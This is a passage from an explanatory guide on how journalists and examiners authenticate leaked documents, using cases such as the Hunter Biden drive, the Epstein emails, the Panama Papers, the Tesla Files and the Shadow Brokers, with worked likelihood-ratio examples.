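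Green and Williams couldn't verify the most disputed email on the drive because it had no usable signature. The email, dated May 2017, set out shares in a proposed deal with a Chinese energy company and included the line "10 held by H for the big guy?" Tony Bobulinski, who received it, told CBS this meant that Hunter would hold 10% for his father. James Gilliar, who wrote it, told the Wall Street Journal that Joe Biden was not involved. Neither man seems to have disputed that the email was real, so the outside evidence for its authenticity is fairly good. That doesn't establish that Joe Biden had a share in the deal, and CBS reported that the laptop had produced no direct evidence that he benefited from his son's business.

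Politicians often ignored these distinctions. Emptywheel, a blog by the journalist Marcy Wheeler, criticised James Comer, the Republican who was about to lead the House Oversight Committee, for calling the laptop "real" when the experts could authenticate only a small part of the drive. A commenter on the post made the opposite mistake, arguing that if only 10% of the contents could be authenticated, the other 90% was unreal. Snopes' *Latest in the Hunter Biden Laptop Saga* (2022) concluded more cautiously that evidence was mounting that "much (but not all)" of the public material was real.

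In Emptywheel's *WaPo Is Suppressing Information that Might Debunk Devlin Barrett’s Latest Spin*, Wheeler recounts that she also asked the Post at least twice to release the two experts' reports. The request was reasonable, because readers can't tell from a total of 22,000 whether a particular email is among them. WikiLeaks, by contrast, gives the result for every Podesta email.

### The Epstein archive

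Bloomberg News (2025) obtained more than 18,000 emails from the personal Yahoo account of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in August 2019, and described how it vetted them. Its reporters used software to recheck every DKIM signature they found. For the years 2013 to 2022, when signatures were common in the inbox, about 45% of messages validated. The share rose from about 20% in 2013 to nearly two thirds by 2020, as more senders adopted DKIM.

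The reporters also checked alignment and found that the signing domain matched the domain in the visible From address in 55% of cases. They inspected the rest by hand and traced them all to mailing-list providers and similar services. The 55% probably refers to the messages that had validated. If so, about a quarter of the mail from those years had a valid signature from the apparent sender's own domain (0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.25).

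The signature checks probably didn't verify the messages that matter most. Bloomberg gives 2020 as the year with the highest verification rate, but Epstein was dead by then, and much of the mail that arrived was presumably newsletters and other automatic messages, which large mailing services routinely sign. Bloomberg News' *Takeaways From Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell’s Emails* (2025) reports that the account was busiest between 2005 and 2008. Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell exchanged at least 650 emails, about 203 of them in the first half of 2008. Bloomberg's articles on Maxwell therefore depend heavily on mail from before the period its signature figures cover.

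*How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025) quotes the reporters' explanation that, for the older mail, they relied more on the verification results that mail servers had recorded in the headers on delivery. Fewer than 1% of the recorded checks had failed, and a manual review of the failures found nothing suspicious. No message mentioned a verification method introduced after its date. In spot checks, the header formats matched what each mail provider used at the time.

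The failure rate of under 1% is compatible with the validation rate of 45% because the servers checked the mail on delivery, and because the 45% is a share of all messages, including those that were never signed. The recorded results are also weaker evidence, because a forger could change one sentence in a genuine email from 2007 without touching its headers, and the recorded results and header formats would still look right. The reporters argued that so much consistent metadata, spanning two decades, would be difficult to generate. Like the volume of the Biden data, this is strong evidence against wholesale invention but only slight evidence against a few careful edits.

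Besides checking headers, Bloomberg compared the emails with public information, interviewed people involved and corroborated the sources of important attachments. Four independent experts reviewed Bloomberg's methods and said they followed best practice. Bloomberg concluded that it had strongly authenticated some of the emails. It found no meaningful evidence of fakery, but it did find evidence that some emails had been deleted.

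### What the verified messages show about the rest

The 22,000 verified emails on the Biden drive show that whoever assembled it had a large amount of real mail. They also make some forgeries harder, because an invented message has to be consistent with the genuine ones around it. But they don't rule out forgeries, because a thief with access to a real mailbox has the material needed for a tainted leak, which mixes forged messages with genuine ones.

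If someone without a signing key had added 50 forged emails to the drive, they could not have given them valid signatures. The forgeries would be among the roughly 107,000 emails that Green and Williams could not verify. The experts would still have verified the same 22,000, so the verified share is almost no evidence about whether such forgeries exist.

Whether a genuine message verifies depends on its date, the sender's mail provider, and how people have stored and copied it since. Old messages and messages from small organisations are less likely to pass, so the verified emails are not a random sample of the archive and can't show how much of the rest is genuine. A forger who knows this can invent an email from a sender who never signed, and its missing signature will look normal.

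A reporter could draw her own random sample from the unverified emails and check those by other means, such as asking their recipients. This works well against large-scale forgery. If 1% of the 107,000 were forged, a sample of 300 would include at least one forgery about 95% of the time. With only 50 forgeries, the chance falls to about 13%. A sample with no forgeries can therefore justify some confidence in the archive as a whole, but a reporter publishing an accusation based on one email still has to authenticate that email, as the Post's rule required.

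Deleting emails from a leak doesn't cause any signature check to fail, and it can make the results look better. If 45 of 100 emails verify and someone removes ten of the unsigned ones, the share that verifies rises from 45% to 50%. Tait pointed out in 2016 that the signatures on the Podesta emails could not show whether the hackers had withheld anything.

In November 2025 Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaked data, announced that it also had about 18,700 emails from the same Epstein account. Its description, which beSpacific reproduces, says that its source denied being Bloomberg's source. Small differences between the two copies support this. For example, Bloomberg's includes mail that arrived in 2022, while the other ends in December 2021. Comparing the copies could reveal messages that someone removed or changed in only one of them, but not messages that Epstein,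 or anyone else with access to the account, deleted before either copy was made.

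## File metadata and forensic examination

Most files in a corporate leak never passed through a mail server, so they have no signature to check. Examiners instead look at the traces software left in and around them, such as names, times, version numbers and remnants of deleted text. A careful forger can fake nearly all of these, so metadata is more useful for catching careless forgeries than for proving a file genuine.

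### Office files, databases and disks

A modern Word document is a ZIP archive of small text files. One records the author, the last person to save the document, and when it was created and last saved. Another records the software version and the total editing time. Suppose the heater memo is dated 4 March, but its metadata shows a creation date of 19 June and two minutes of editing. This doesn't prove forgery, because a secretary may have pasted the text into a new file in June, but the examiner can ask the leaker to explain the discrepancy.

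Word also labels stretches of text with random numbers that identify the editing session in which someone typed that text. Two documents that share several of these numbers probably descend from the same file. If the leaked memo shares several with an undisputed company memo, its writer probably started from real company material. However, a forger who typed over a genuine memo would produce the same result. If the figure 12 has a different session number from the text around it, someone entered it in a separate editing session.

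Anyone can open the archive and edit the author and dates in a few minutes. Making all the metadata consistent takes more care, because the listed software version must have existed on the claimed date and the recorded editing time must be plausible for the length of the text.

Ordinary handling also changes the evidence. Copying a document preserves the dates stored inside it, but the operating system keeps a separate set that can change. On Windows, copying a file to a memory stick normally gives the copy a new creation time but keeps the old modification time, so a file nobody has tampered with can appear to have been modified before it was created. Saving the document in another program can also replace the metadata inside it. In the 2017 leak from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, some spreadsheets showed traces of a Russian-language edition of Excel, which is evidence about who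 handled the files, not who wrote them.

Databases often number rows in order of entry, so a row dated March but numbered among rows from June needs an explanation. An administrator can still insert a false row with a plausible number. Databases also often keep deleted rows until new data overwrites them, but leaks seldom include the database itself. The leaker usually exports a table to a spreadsheet, which keeps the visible columns but loses the deleted rows and the change log.

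A *disk image* preserves the most evidence because it copies every byte on a drive, including fragments of deleted files in areas that the operating system treats as empty. The examiner connects the drive through a device that blocks writing, makes the image and immediately records its hash. Faking a whole disk convincingly is hard because many logs, timestamps and fragments have to agree. Dragging folders to a memory stick copies almost none of this evidence, and opening files on the original drive starts to destroy it, as repeated handling did to the Hunter Biden drive that The Washington Post received.

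### PDFs

Software that edits a PDF can add each change at the end of the file and leave the older version in place, so an examiner can remove the additions and read the earlier version. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, tried this on a sample of the 4,085 PDFs that the US Justice Department released on 19 December 2025 from its files on Jeffrey Epstein. The first PDF had two additions, the later of which stamped a serial number on the page. The earlier one contained a record, invisible in normal PDF readers, that named the department's text-recognition software and gave a time of 14:32 on 18 December. The department had removed nearly all other metadata and evidently missed this record.

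The metadata dates in these files show only when the department processed them, not how old the documents are. Of the 4,085 PDFs, 3,609 had a creation date, which was either 18 or 19 December 2025 and always matched the modification date.

Some pages that looked like scans had no dust, staple marks or paper edges, and tilted by exactly the same amount on page after page. Wyatt thinks it highly likely that software turned digital documents into images and then added the tilt. A simulated scan would be suspicious in a leak from a stranger, because it hides a document's digital history. Here it appears to be a by-product of how the department prepared the files.

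Examiners' tools can also mislead them. When two common programs were used to check which version of the PDF format the files used, one counted 209 files in version 1.3 and the other counted 3,817, because the second ignored changes in the later additions. A forger can set a PDF's author and dates to anything, and printing the document to a new PDF discards its history.

### Stray equals signs in the Epstein emails

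Many emails in the Justice Department's Epstein releases contain equals signs in the middle of words and odd strings such as =A0. Ingebrigtsen (2026), in *Even more about Quoted-Printable mis-decoding*, attributes them to a badly written conversion program, though a reader could mistake them for a code, a redaction or signs of tampering.

Email was designed for short lines of unaccented English text. To send anything else, mail programs use an encoding called *quoted-printable*. It replaces each unusual byte with an equals sign and a two-character code, and adds an equals sign at the end of a line to show that the line continues below. The receiving program is supposed to reverse both changes.

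The curly apostrophe in "She's" needs three codes, so the encoded word is `She=E2=80=99s`. In one released email, the first and third codes had become unreadable symbols and `=80` was still there. Ingebrigtsen reproduced this with a few lines of code:

1. The program finds `=E2` and replaces its three characters with one, which moves the rest of the text two places to the left.
2. It resumes searching at the position where `=E2` used to end. Because the text has moved, that position is now past the equals sign of `=80`.
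3. It therefore misses `=80`, finds `=99` and converts that.

The lone equals signs seem to come from a similar mistake at line ends, where the sign remained and the first character of the next line disappeared. In places the formatting tag `</span>` had become `=/span>`, so the program meant to remove such tags no longer recognised it. Ingebrigtsen inferred this from the damaged text rather than from the department's software, but the explanation predicts the errors well.

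An examiner who finds a strange mark should therefore check whether it follows a mechanical rule before looking for a meaning. If every other long message in a collection has the same fault, a long message without it probably reached the collection by a different route. However, the fault is not evidence that a message was genuine before the conversion.

### Photographs and the Xinjiang Police Files

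Digital cameras write their model, the time, the settings and often a serial number into each picture, and phones may add the location. Free software can change all of this data, and most social networks and many messaging apps remove it. The Justice Department's conversion also removed it when it turned photographs into low-resolution images.

Photo metadata was important in a 2022 leak from police computers in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have detained Uyghurs and other minorities in camps. An anonymous hacker gave tens of thousands of files to the researcher Adrian Zenz. Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, reproduces photographs from the Tekes County Detention Centre, with metadata from a single Canon camera with a single serial number:

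| Date | Time | Number in the file name |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2017 | 10:44 to 10:52 | 3337 to 3352 |
| 28 September 2017 | 19:36 | 4150 |
| 14 February 2018 | 12:30 to 12:35 | 7742 to 7750 |
| 25 August 2018 | 11:26 | 0196 |
| 25 September 2018 | 16:28 to 16:32 | 0398 to 0410 |

The numbers rise with the dates and restart during 2018, as they would on a camera whose counter resets after 9999. A forger could have produced this pattern, but only if they had thought to include it.

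The timestamps also help in interpreting the pictures. In the September 2018 series, police enter a room, hood and shackle detainees, and question one in a "tiger chair", a restraint used in interrogations, within about four minutes. Axios' *New trove of Xinjiang data includes rare images from inside camps* (2022) notes that researchers believe the tiger-chair photograph shows a security drill. A viewer could therefore mistake an authentic photograph of a drill for one of a real interrogation.

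The leak's best-known images, 5,074 photographs of people whom police had registered or detained, had no camera metadata. According to Zenz, later processing may have removed the data, or the camera may have been connected directly to a police computer. Decrypting and decoding had also damaged some images, leaving wrong colours or only the top of the picture. Zenz relied instead on the file names, which contained an identity number and a time. Chinese identity numbers include the holder's birth date and sex, so his team could sort the photographs by age and sex and look for faces that did not match. They found few. He also matched 209 of the numbers to sources outside the leak.

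Zenz used file creation times to date some undated documents, which is riskier. One photograph of a police command centre has a file name that reads as 18:14 on 18 October 2018, but its creation date is 2 November. Four of the spreadsheets he cites have the same creation date, 27 October 2018, which may be the day someone copied them. A creation date is best treated as the latest time the document could have been written.

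He acknowledges that someone could leak fabricated files to discredit research on the camps, but argues that the amount of non-public material makes this implausible. In *China* (2022), a report by the German broadcaster DW, he adds that images in such quantity are much harder to fake than documents. Image generators have weakened that argument since 2022.

The outside checks have held up better. VOA's *Leaked Xinjiang Files Are Not Just 'Lies and Rumors'* reports that the BBC phoned the numbers listed for more than 150 police and government officials, and several who answered confirmed their names and jobs. Uyghurs abroad recognised missing relatives, and location data placed some photographs near the detention centre. The media group that did these checks could not verify every file. China's foreign ministry dismissed the leak as lies and rumours, and its embassy in Washington did not answer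 reporters' specific questions.

Peer review adds only limited evidence that the files are authentic. The Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the ‘Xinjiang Police Files’* quotes the journal's reply to a critic of the research who asked how it had vetted the files. The reply said that both reviewers had access to the metadata, which doesn't establish how closely they examined it.

### The Calibri case

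A document can also contain something that did not exist on its supposed date. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, linked the family of Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to offshore companies that owned London flats. His daughter Maryam gave investigators a trust deed dated February 2006 to show that she was only a trustee. The deed was not part of the leak. In 2017 a British document examiner, Robert Radley, noticed that its typeface was Calibri, which Microsoft did not release commercially until January 2007. The investigators concluded that someone had backdated the deed.

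The defence pointed out that Microsoft had distributed test versions of its software with Calibri earlier, and Radley accepted this under cross-examination. A deed typed in Calibri in early 2006 was therefore possible, but very unlikely. If, to use invented figures, 1 in 1,000 genuine deeds from that month used Calibri, and half of the deeds typed after 2007 and backdated did, the likelihood ratio would be 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 1 to 500, which counts against the deed's authenticity. A Pakistani court convicted Maryam Nawaz in 2018, and an appeal court acquitted her in 2022.

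A typeface from the right period is weak evidence that a document is authentic, because a forger can choose one. The examiner also has to know whether the page is an original print or a later printout, because a computer that lacks an old file's typeface may substitute a newer one. In 2004, critics used similar typographical arguments against the Killian memos, which concerned George W. Bush's military service.

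### The Tesla Files

In May 2023 the German business newspaper Handelsblatt began publishing stories based on more than 100 gigabytes of data that insiders had taken from the carmaker Tesla. *Zu gefährlich für die Straße* (Bender, Dörner and colleagues, 2023) reports 23,398 files, most of them apparently from Jira, a program that companies use to assign and discuss tasks. A letter from the newspaper's editor, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla 100 GB Data Bomb Turned Over To Handelsblatt*, lists 1,388 PDFs, 1,015 spreadsheets and 213 presentations. Twelve people spent six months working on the files.

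The first insider approached Handelsblatt in November 2022. In December, reporters met insiders for two days and watched them search Tesla's system, open files and save them without ever being denied access. The reporters therefore had far better evidence of provenance than is available for most leaks, although seeing an insider open some files doesn't authenticate the others.

Handelsblatt then asked the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, a German research centre, to examine the data. Its experts found no indication that the data came from outside Tesla's IT systems or their surroundings, and no traces of manipulation that would disprove its authenticity. But they could not rule out a professional forgery, because nobody had secured the data forensically when it left Tesla, for example by making a disk image and recording its hash.

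electrive's *Data leaked appears to show Tesla Autopilot malfunctions* turned this into a statement that Fraunhofer had confirmed the data's authenticity. The actual finding is weaker. How much it is worth depends on how often a forgery would have left traces in the material the experts had. Suppose that 95% of genuine collections show no sign of forgery. If the experts have complete disk images, perhaps only 10% of forged collections would look equally clean, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If they have loose copies, perhaps 60% would, and the ratio is about 1.6. These figures are invented, but the Tesla data was closer to loose copies than to disk images.

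The finding was also about the collection as a whole, so it doesn't rule out a tainted leak. The word "surroundings" could include more than Tesla's own servers.

The best evidence came from the complaint tables. Each table's file name included a code for a type of problem, such as 27973 for a customer's report of unintended acceleration and 26977 for a crash. The tables covered 2015 to March 2022 and listed more than 2,400 complaints of self-acceleration, more than 1,500 braking problems and more than 1,000 crashes. A forger with one real table could have copied the codes, but could not have invented thousands of customers who would confirm their entries. The reporters contacted dozens of customers in several countries, and Bender and colleagues write that all of them confirmed the information. Some provided their correspondence with Tesla or videos of the accident. A former manager checked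 the leaked figure for his salary against his own papers, and it matched to the cent.

If a tenth of the entries in the tables had been invented and the reporters had picked 40 customers at random, the chance that all 40 were genuine would have been about 1.5% (0.9 to the power of 40). Large-scale invention was therefore very unlikely. The customers could confirm what they had told Tesla, but not that its driver-assistance software had caused their accidents. They also couldn't vouch for other kinds of file, such as a 2018 engineering presentation or a 2022 report on faults in the Cybertruck, Tesla's electric pickup. The reporters followed up some of the Jira entries, but the employees named in them did not reply.

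Tesla answered none of the 65 questions Handelsblatt sent it. Its lawyer, Joseph Alm, demanded a copy of the data and the deletion of all other copies. He wrote that Tesla had reason to believe a "disgruntled former employee" had misused his access as a service technician. A company is unlikely to demand the return of files it never had, so the letter was fairly good evidence that real data had leaked. In August 2023 Tesla told the attorney general of Maine that two former employees had taken confidential information and given it to Handelsblatt. Tesla thereby confirmed the general source of the data, but not the authenticity of any particular document.

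### Marks that identify the source

The details that help authenticate a document can also reveal who leaked it. Many colour laser printers add a grid of tiny yellow dots to every page, and the dots encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. They are almost invisible on paper, but a good scan preserves them.

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, printed a secret report on Russian hacking of election systems and mailed it to the news site The Intercept. The site showed the government a copy to check that it was real. It later published a scan that still had the printer's tracking dots. Robert Graham, the researcher who tested the Podesta emails, decoded the dots to identify the printer and the time of printing, 6:20 on 9 May.

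The FBI's affidavit doesn't mention the dots, which became the famous part of the story. According to the affidavit, creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. The agency's logs showed that six people had printed the report, and only one of them, Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. The FBI questioned and arrested her before the article appeared. She was sentenced to five years and three months.

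An organisation can also mark a document by giving each recipient a slightly different text. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Ten such gaps allow 1,024 versions (2 to the power of 10). Retyping an email removes the spacing pattern but keeps any differences in wording.

Such marks can also confuse authentication. If two employees leak their own copies of one memo, the hashes will differ even though both copies are authentic. A reporter who compares the hashes might suspect tampering, and if she publishes the differences between the copies to explain the mismatch, she may identify both sources.

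### How much of the original to hand over

An examiner can learn the most from the original file, but that version is also the most likely to identify the leaker. As a compromise, a reporter can give the original to a single trusted examiner and publish only a retyped or paraphrased text. The reporter can also keep the original offline and record its hash, so that a later dispute doesn't depend on the published copy. When asking the company for comment, the reporter can describe the document's contents without sending it. If Handelsblatt had returned the data as Tesla demanded, Tesla could have compared the exact set of files with its access logs.

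These precautions work better when many people could have opened the file. Bender and colleagues cite a 2018 internal email warning that user groups with more than 25,000 members had access to confidential Tesla data. By contrast, an AI company's cluster configuration may well be accessible to only a dozen engineers, in which case a leak already narrows the search to them. One more detail, such as a setting that someone changed the next day, may narrow it to one person.

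A source in that position has good reason to provide only a transcript or a cropped screenshot, which has almost none of the metadata an examiner needs. A forger would prefer to do the same and can give the same reason, so refusing to hand over the original is weak evidence either way. If it is safe to meet, the source can let an examiner inspect the file on the source's own device, or watch it being opened in the company's system as Handelsblatt's reporters did, without taking a copy. But opening it again may add another entry to the access log.

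## Internal consistency and comparison with records known to be genuine

A forger can edit a file's metadata in minutes, but writing text that agrees with everything else a company has written is harder. Examiners therefore check whether the parts of a leak agree with one another and with genuine records obtained separately.

### Comparing the parts of a leak with one another

Suppose the heater memo arrives in a folder with 60 other documents. It is dated 4 March and describes test report 215. If the company numbers its reports in order, report 216 shouldn't be dated February. If the memo lists the heaters as coming from batch 17, the production records should show at least 400 heaters in that batch. No other document should show that the head of safety joined in April. And if a later email mentions "the table on page 2", the memo should have a table on its second page.

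Writing habits are another check. Nicole Didi, a Swiss adviser who dealt with the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, complained to it for 19 months, often in capitals and with long rows of exclamation marks. A habit this obvious is easy to copy. Less noticeable habits, such as the way someone writes dates, used to be better evidence, but a forger with a few genuine emails can now ask a language model to write more in the same style.

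Consistency within a leak is fairly weak evidence that the records are genuine, because a careful forger can plan for it. Inconsistency is stronger evidence of forgery, but genuine records also contain mistakes and sometimes lies. OCCRP's *Offshore Cover-Ups* reports that Mossack Fonseca, after learning that a director of some of its companies had a criminal conviction, told its offices to replace him and backdate the change, in some cases by a decade. Finnish reporters found that the firm had also registered dead people as directors, according to ICIJ's *Global headlines and a public reckoning*. An examiner who noticed that a director had taken office after his death might well suspect that the leaker had forged the record, but if the firm made the false record itself, the record is authentic even though it is inaccurate.

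### The Panama Papers

In early 2015 an anonymous source using the name John Doe offered Mossack Fonseca's internal files to Bastian Obermayer, a reporter at the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The firm sold shell companies, which let their owners hold money and property without being named. The leak grew to 11.5 million documents (2.6 terabytes) on 214,488 companies and similar entities. Nieman Lab counts 4.8 million emails and 2.1 million PDFs among them. The newspaper shared the files with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), and the first stories appeared on 3 April 2016.

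The source refused to meet anyone. Wolfgang Krach, one of the newspaper's editors, said in an interview carried by Malaysiakini that he did not know how the source had got the files. The reporters knew so little about where the files came from that they had to rely mainly on the contents.

The first sample concerned 123 shell companies. An Argentine prosecutor suspected that businesspeople had used them to smuggle about $65 million out of the country, and an investment fund was suing in Nevada to obtain the firm's papers on them. Obermayer recounts in *This is John Doe. Interested in data?* that the sample included some of those papers and named the real owners of two of the companies. The match with the lawsuit was weak evidence, since a forger could have read about the case. The owners' names would have been better evidence, but there was nothing in the public record to compare them with.

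The firm's filing system allowed a better test. The firm kept a numbered folder for each company, with its emails, contracts and passport copies. In *Panamá Papers*, their book on the investigation, Obermaier and Obermayer (2016) describe a spreadsheet in the leak that listed more than 200,000 companies with their folder numbers. At that point they had only the folders numbered below 1,000, so if the spreadsheet had been forged, any folder that arrived later could have contradicted one of the roughly 199,000 remaining entries.

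They used the spreadsheet to follow up a case involving the German company Siemens:

1. Court papers in a case against a former Siemens board member said that a manager, whom the book calls Hans-Joachim K., had run secret accounts. He had named a company called Casa Grande.
2. A record of testimony gave its full name, Casa Grande Development.
3. A public database listed that company, with Mossack Fonseca as its agent and three women as directors. It showed no connection with Siemens.
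4. The leaked spreadsheet gave the company's folder number, and the folder contained a power of attorney for one of K.'s former Siemens colleagues.

The testimony and the folder both contained a connection that was missing from the public database. This is good evidence, though a forger who had found the testimony could have copied the connection from it.

Authenticating the files didn't show that their contents were accurate. One record showed almost $500 million in gold in K.'s account in the Bahamas, and the reporters wondered whether it was a bookkeeping error. The cellist Sergei Roldugin answered "no" on a form for a Swiss bank account that asked whether the owner of a company had any connection with politically exposed people. Obermaier and Obermayer call the answer a flagrant lie, because Roldugin is godfather to Vladimir Putin's daughter.

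The most important check compared the leak with older Mossack Fonseca files. Obermayer and Gerard Ryle, ICIJ's director, already had about a million of these from an earlier source. ICIJ's *The story that rocked the world* describes how Ryle travelled to Munich, where the reporters spent hours comparing the two sets and found that they matched. The match was strong evidence that John Doe had access to the firm's real records, but it could not directly confirm documents missing from the older set, including everything the firm had written since.

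German authorities had also bought Mossack Fonseca data from a whistleblower. The newspaper's own account, reproduced in Artepolítica's *About the Panama Papers*, describes this set as much older and smaller, covering a few hundred companies. According to DW's *What about the hack?* (2016), prosecutors paid nearly €1 million for it. Commerzbank later paid €17.1 million in fines, and two other German banks paid €20 million each. Banks are unlikely to pay such sums over invented clients, so the purchased data was very probably real. It isn't clear whether it came from the same source as the older documents that the reporters used for comparison. If it did, the fines are also evidence that those documents were genuine.

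*More data than you have ever seen* (Pareek, 2016) reports that the reporters also compared the leak with public registers, witness testimony and court rulings, and cross-checked passport copies. OCCRP's *Under Scrutiny* adds property records and financial disclosures. Company registers could confirm that a company existed and who its official directors were, but often the only directors listed were stand-ins supplied by the firm. The registers usually couldn't confirm who owned the company, which was the subject of most of the stories.

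About 400 journalists in some 80 countries shared the work on the Panama Papers. They came from 109 news organisations, according to Press Gazette's *Panama Papers*. Ryle said in Fortune's *Behind the Panama Papers* (2016) that anyone with questions about Brazilian documents could find a Brazilian reporter who knew the language, the local registers and the people to call. The partners searched one central copy and never held the files themselves, which made it harder for altered versions to circulate.

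The reporters searched for names from lists, such as more than 600 from a United Nations sanctions list, and followed up the matches, so the documents they checked weren't a random sample. Krach said his newspaper had cross-checked thousands of documents, but even 10,000 would be less than 0.1% of the leak.

After publication, the firm's co-founder Ramón Fonseca told a Panamanian television channel that the documents were authentic and that hackers had stolen them. His statement was strong evidence for the collection as a whole, because the firm had every reason to deny this if it could. It was much weaker evidence for any single document, because he can't have checked all 11.5 million in two days.

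### The firm's second leak and the prosecutions

By mid-2018 Süddeutsche Zeitung had obtained a second set of the firm's files, dating from early 2016 to the end of 2017. In these emails, employees and clients treat the first leak as genuine. According to ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm’s Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*, staff discovered on 9 March 2016 that someone had copied huge amounts of data. Aides to Petro Poroshenko, then president of Ukraine, later sent the firm an electricity bill to prove that an offshore company was his. If that company had been invented for the first leak, they would have had no reason to send the bill. But the same newspaper received both leaks, and if one person supplied them, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are genuine.

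The second leak also showed that, two months after discovering the breach, the firm still couldn't identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands. One banker complained that the records linked him to an offshore company he had never been involved with. If he was right, the records were wrong about him even though they were authentic.

Later prosecutions supported the leak's authenticity in Germany but made it less clear in Panama. In March 2026 Christoph Zollinger, a former partner in the firm, admitted through his lawyers in a Cologne court that he had aided tax evasion, though he denied founding a criminal organisation. ICIJ estimates that governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion as a result of the investigation. This also suggests the records are genuine, because so many people are unlikely to have paid tax on money that existed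 only in forged documents.

A Panamanian judge acquitted all 28 defendants in the Panama Papers case in June 2024. JURIST's *Panama court acquits all defendants in “Panama Papers” and “Car wash” cases* (2024) explains that prosecutors had submitted evidence from Mossack Fonseca's servers on paper, without the hashes needed to verify it or a proper chain of custody. The judge found the remaining evidence insufficient. Days later, Panama's new president, José Raúl Mulino, called the Panama Papers an international hoax.

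The ruling doesn't support him. Its reported reasons concern how prosecutors preserved and presented the evidence, and none is a finding of forgery. A Panamanian lawyer points out in ICIJ's *Panama’s new president labels Panama Papers a ‘hoax’* (2024) that many of the rejected documents came from the authorities' inspection of the firm's offices, not from the leak. An appeal court upheld the acquittals on 10 August 2026, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Tribunal Superior confirma sentencia absolutoria en caso de Panamá Papers* (2026). Newsroom Panama's *The Closure of the Lava Jato and Panama Papers Cases* (2026) reports that the 118-page decision again found the prosecution's evidence insufficient.

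### The Shadow Brokers

Training logs and cluster configurations are more like software than a law firm's letters, and the closest precedent for authenticating them is a leak of hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction what it said were "cyber weapons" made by the US National Security Agency (NSA). It released some of the files, including program code and instructions. According to Nextgov's *Yup! NSA Got Hacked* (2016), researchers could at first only guess from hints in the code that it was authentic.

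Four days after the announcement, The Intercept's *The NSA Was Hacked, Snowden Documents Confirm* (2016) provided much better evidence. The news site had a copy of the archive that Edward Snowden took from the agency, which included an unpublished 31-page draft manual classified top secret. The manual contained an instruction for NSA staff to use the string ace02468bdf13579 when tracking SECONDDATE, a program that redirects a target's web browser to a server that infects the computer. The same string appeared in 14 of the Shadow Brokers' files, in code for SECONDDATE.

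A string of 16 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, can take about 18 billion billion values (16 to the power of 16). That figure exaggerates the strength of the match, because this string follows a pattern. It lists the even digits of base 16, starting from a, and then the odd ones, starting from b. Another programmer could have thought of the same pattern, but someone inventing a fake SECONDDATE is still very unlikely to have chosen it by chance. Matthew Green, the cryptographer who examined the Hunter Biden drive, called a coincidence unlikely, and the security researcher Matt Suiche ruled one out.

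A forger could also have copied the string, but only with access to the manual, other NSA material or the genuine program. This seems unlikely, partly because the leak also contained attacks on routers and firewalls that, according to Green, the manufacturers were only just learning about. Inventing those attacks would have taken far more skill than copying a string. The Daily Dot notes that former NSA employees also told reporters the code looked legitimate.

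The manual was also a leaked document, so the comparison depended on how well Barton Gellman and other reporters had vetted Snowden's files. The string is also stronger evidence for the SECONDDATE code than for the dozens of other tools released with it. It didn't show how the code had leaked. Snowden suggested that NSA staff might have left the code on an outside server they used for attacks.

### Why unpublished details are worth more

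The matching string was strong evidence because it had never been public. The name SECONDDATE also matched, but that was weak evidence because The Intercept had reported the program's existence in 2014, and any forger could have used the name.

The heater memo shows the difference in numbers. Suppose the company's website names the head of safety, but the code for its test room appears only in internal documents. A supplier has a genuine one and lets the reporter see it. She starts, as before, with odds of 1 to 4 that the memo is genuine. The percentages are invented:

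| Detail that matches | Genuine memos that match | Forged memos that match | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the memo is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the head of safety | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Test-room code, if the forger is an outsider | 95% | 1% | 95 | 96% |
| Test-room code, if the forger is an employee | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 32% |

The value of an unpublished detail depends on who might have forged the document. An angry employee may know the company's room codes as well as the head of safety does. To guard against a forgery by such an employee, the reporter needs a detail from a part of the company where the employee didn't work, or one that the company recorded after the employee left.

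As with any corroboration, the reference document also has to reach the reporter by a route that the leaker doesn't control.

Forgers can copy a published detail, so it can't authenticate later leaks. Since August 2016, for example, anyone has been able to put the string ace02468bdf13579 into a fake NSA tool. A newsroom that expects more documents from the same company therefore has good reason to leave some of the details it checked unpublished. For an AI company, suitable details might include the internal name of a training run or the naming scheme for its machines, but using them requires at least one genuine internal file for comparison.

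### The argument from size

People often argue that a leak is too large to fake. Investigators made versions of this argument about the Hunter Biden data, the Epstein emails and the Xinjiang photographs. The argument works only if forging consistent detail takes a lot of work and mistakes multiply as a forgery grows.

Both were reasonable for the Panama Papers. If forging each document took ten minutes, forging all 11.5 million would take one person about a thousand years of full-time work. The number of possible contradictions grows faster than the number of documents. Ten documents form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 1,000 form 499,500, although the documents in most pairs are unrelated.

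Suppose that each forged document has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that a reporter's checks would catch. If every document she checks is forged, the chance that she finds no mistake is:

| Documents checked | Chance of finding no mistake |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

The size of the leak doesn't appear in this calculation. A reporter who checks ten documents out of 11.5 million has barely stronger evidence than one who checks ten out of a hundred. Size helps indirectly, because a forger can't predict which documents she will choose, and because a large leak usually mentions more people and events that she can check.

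Small leaks don't offer that protection, because a forger needs to produce only a few pages. A few months before John Doe's message, someone had offered Obermayer records of a German political party's supposed secret accounts, containing $26 million. After a week of poor-quality photographs of bank documents and absurd phone calls, the person demanded cash. No rival publication ran the story either, and Obermayer concluded that they too must have judged the papers fake.

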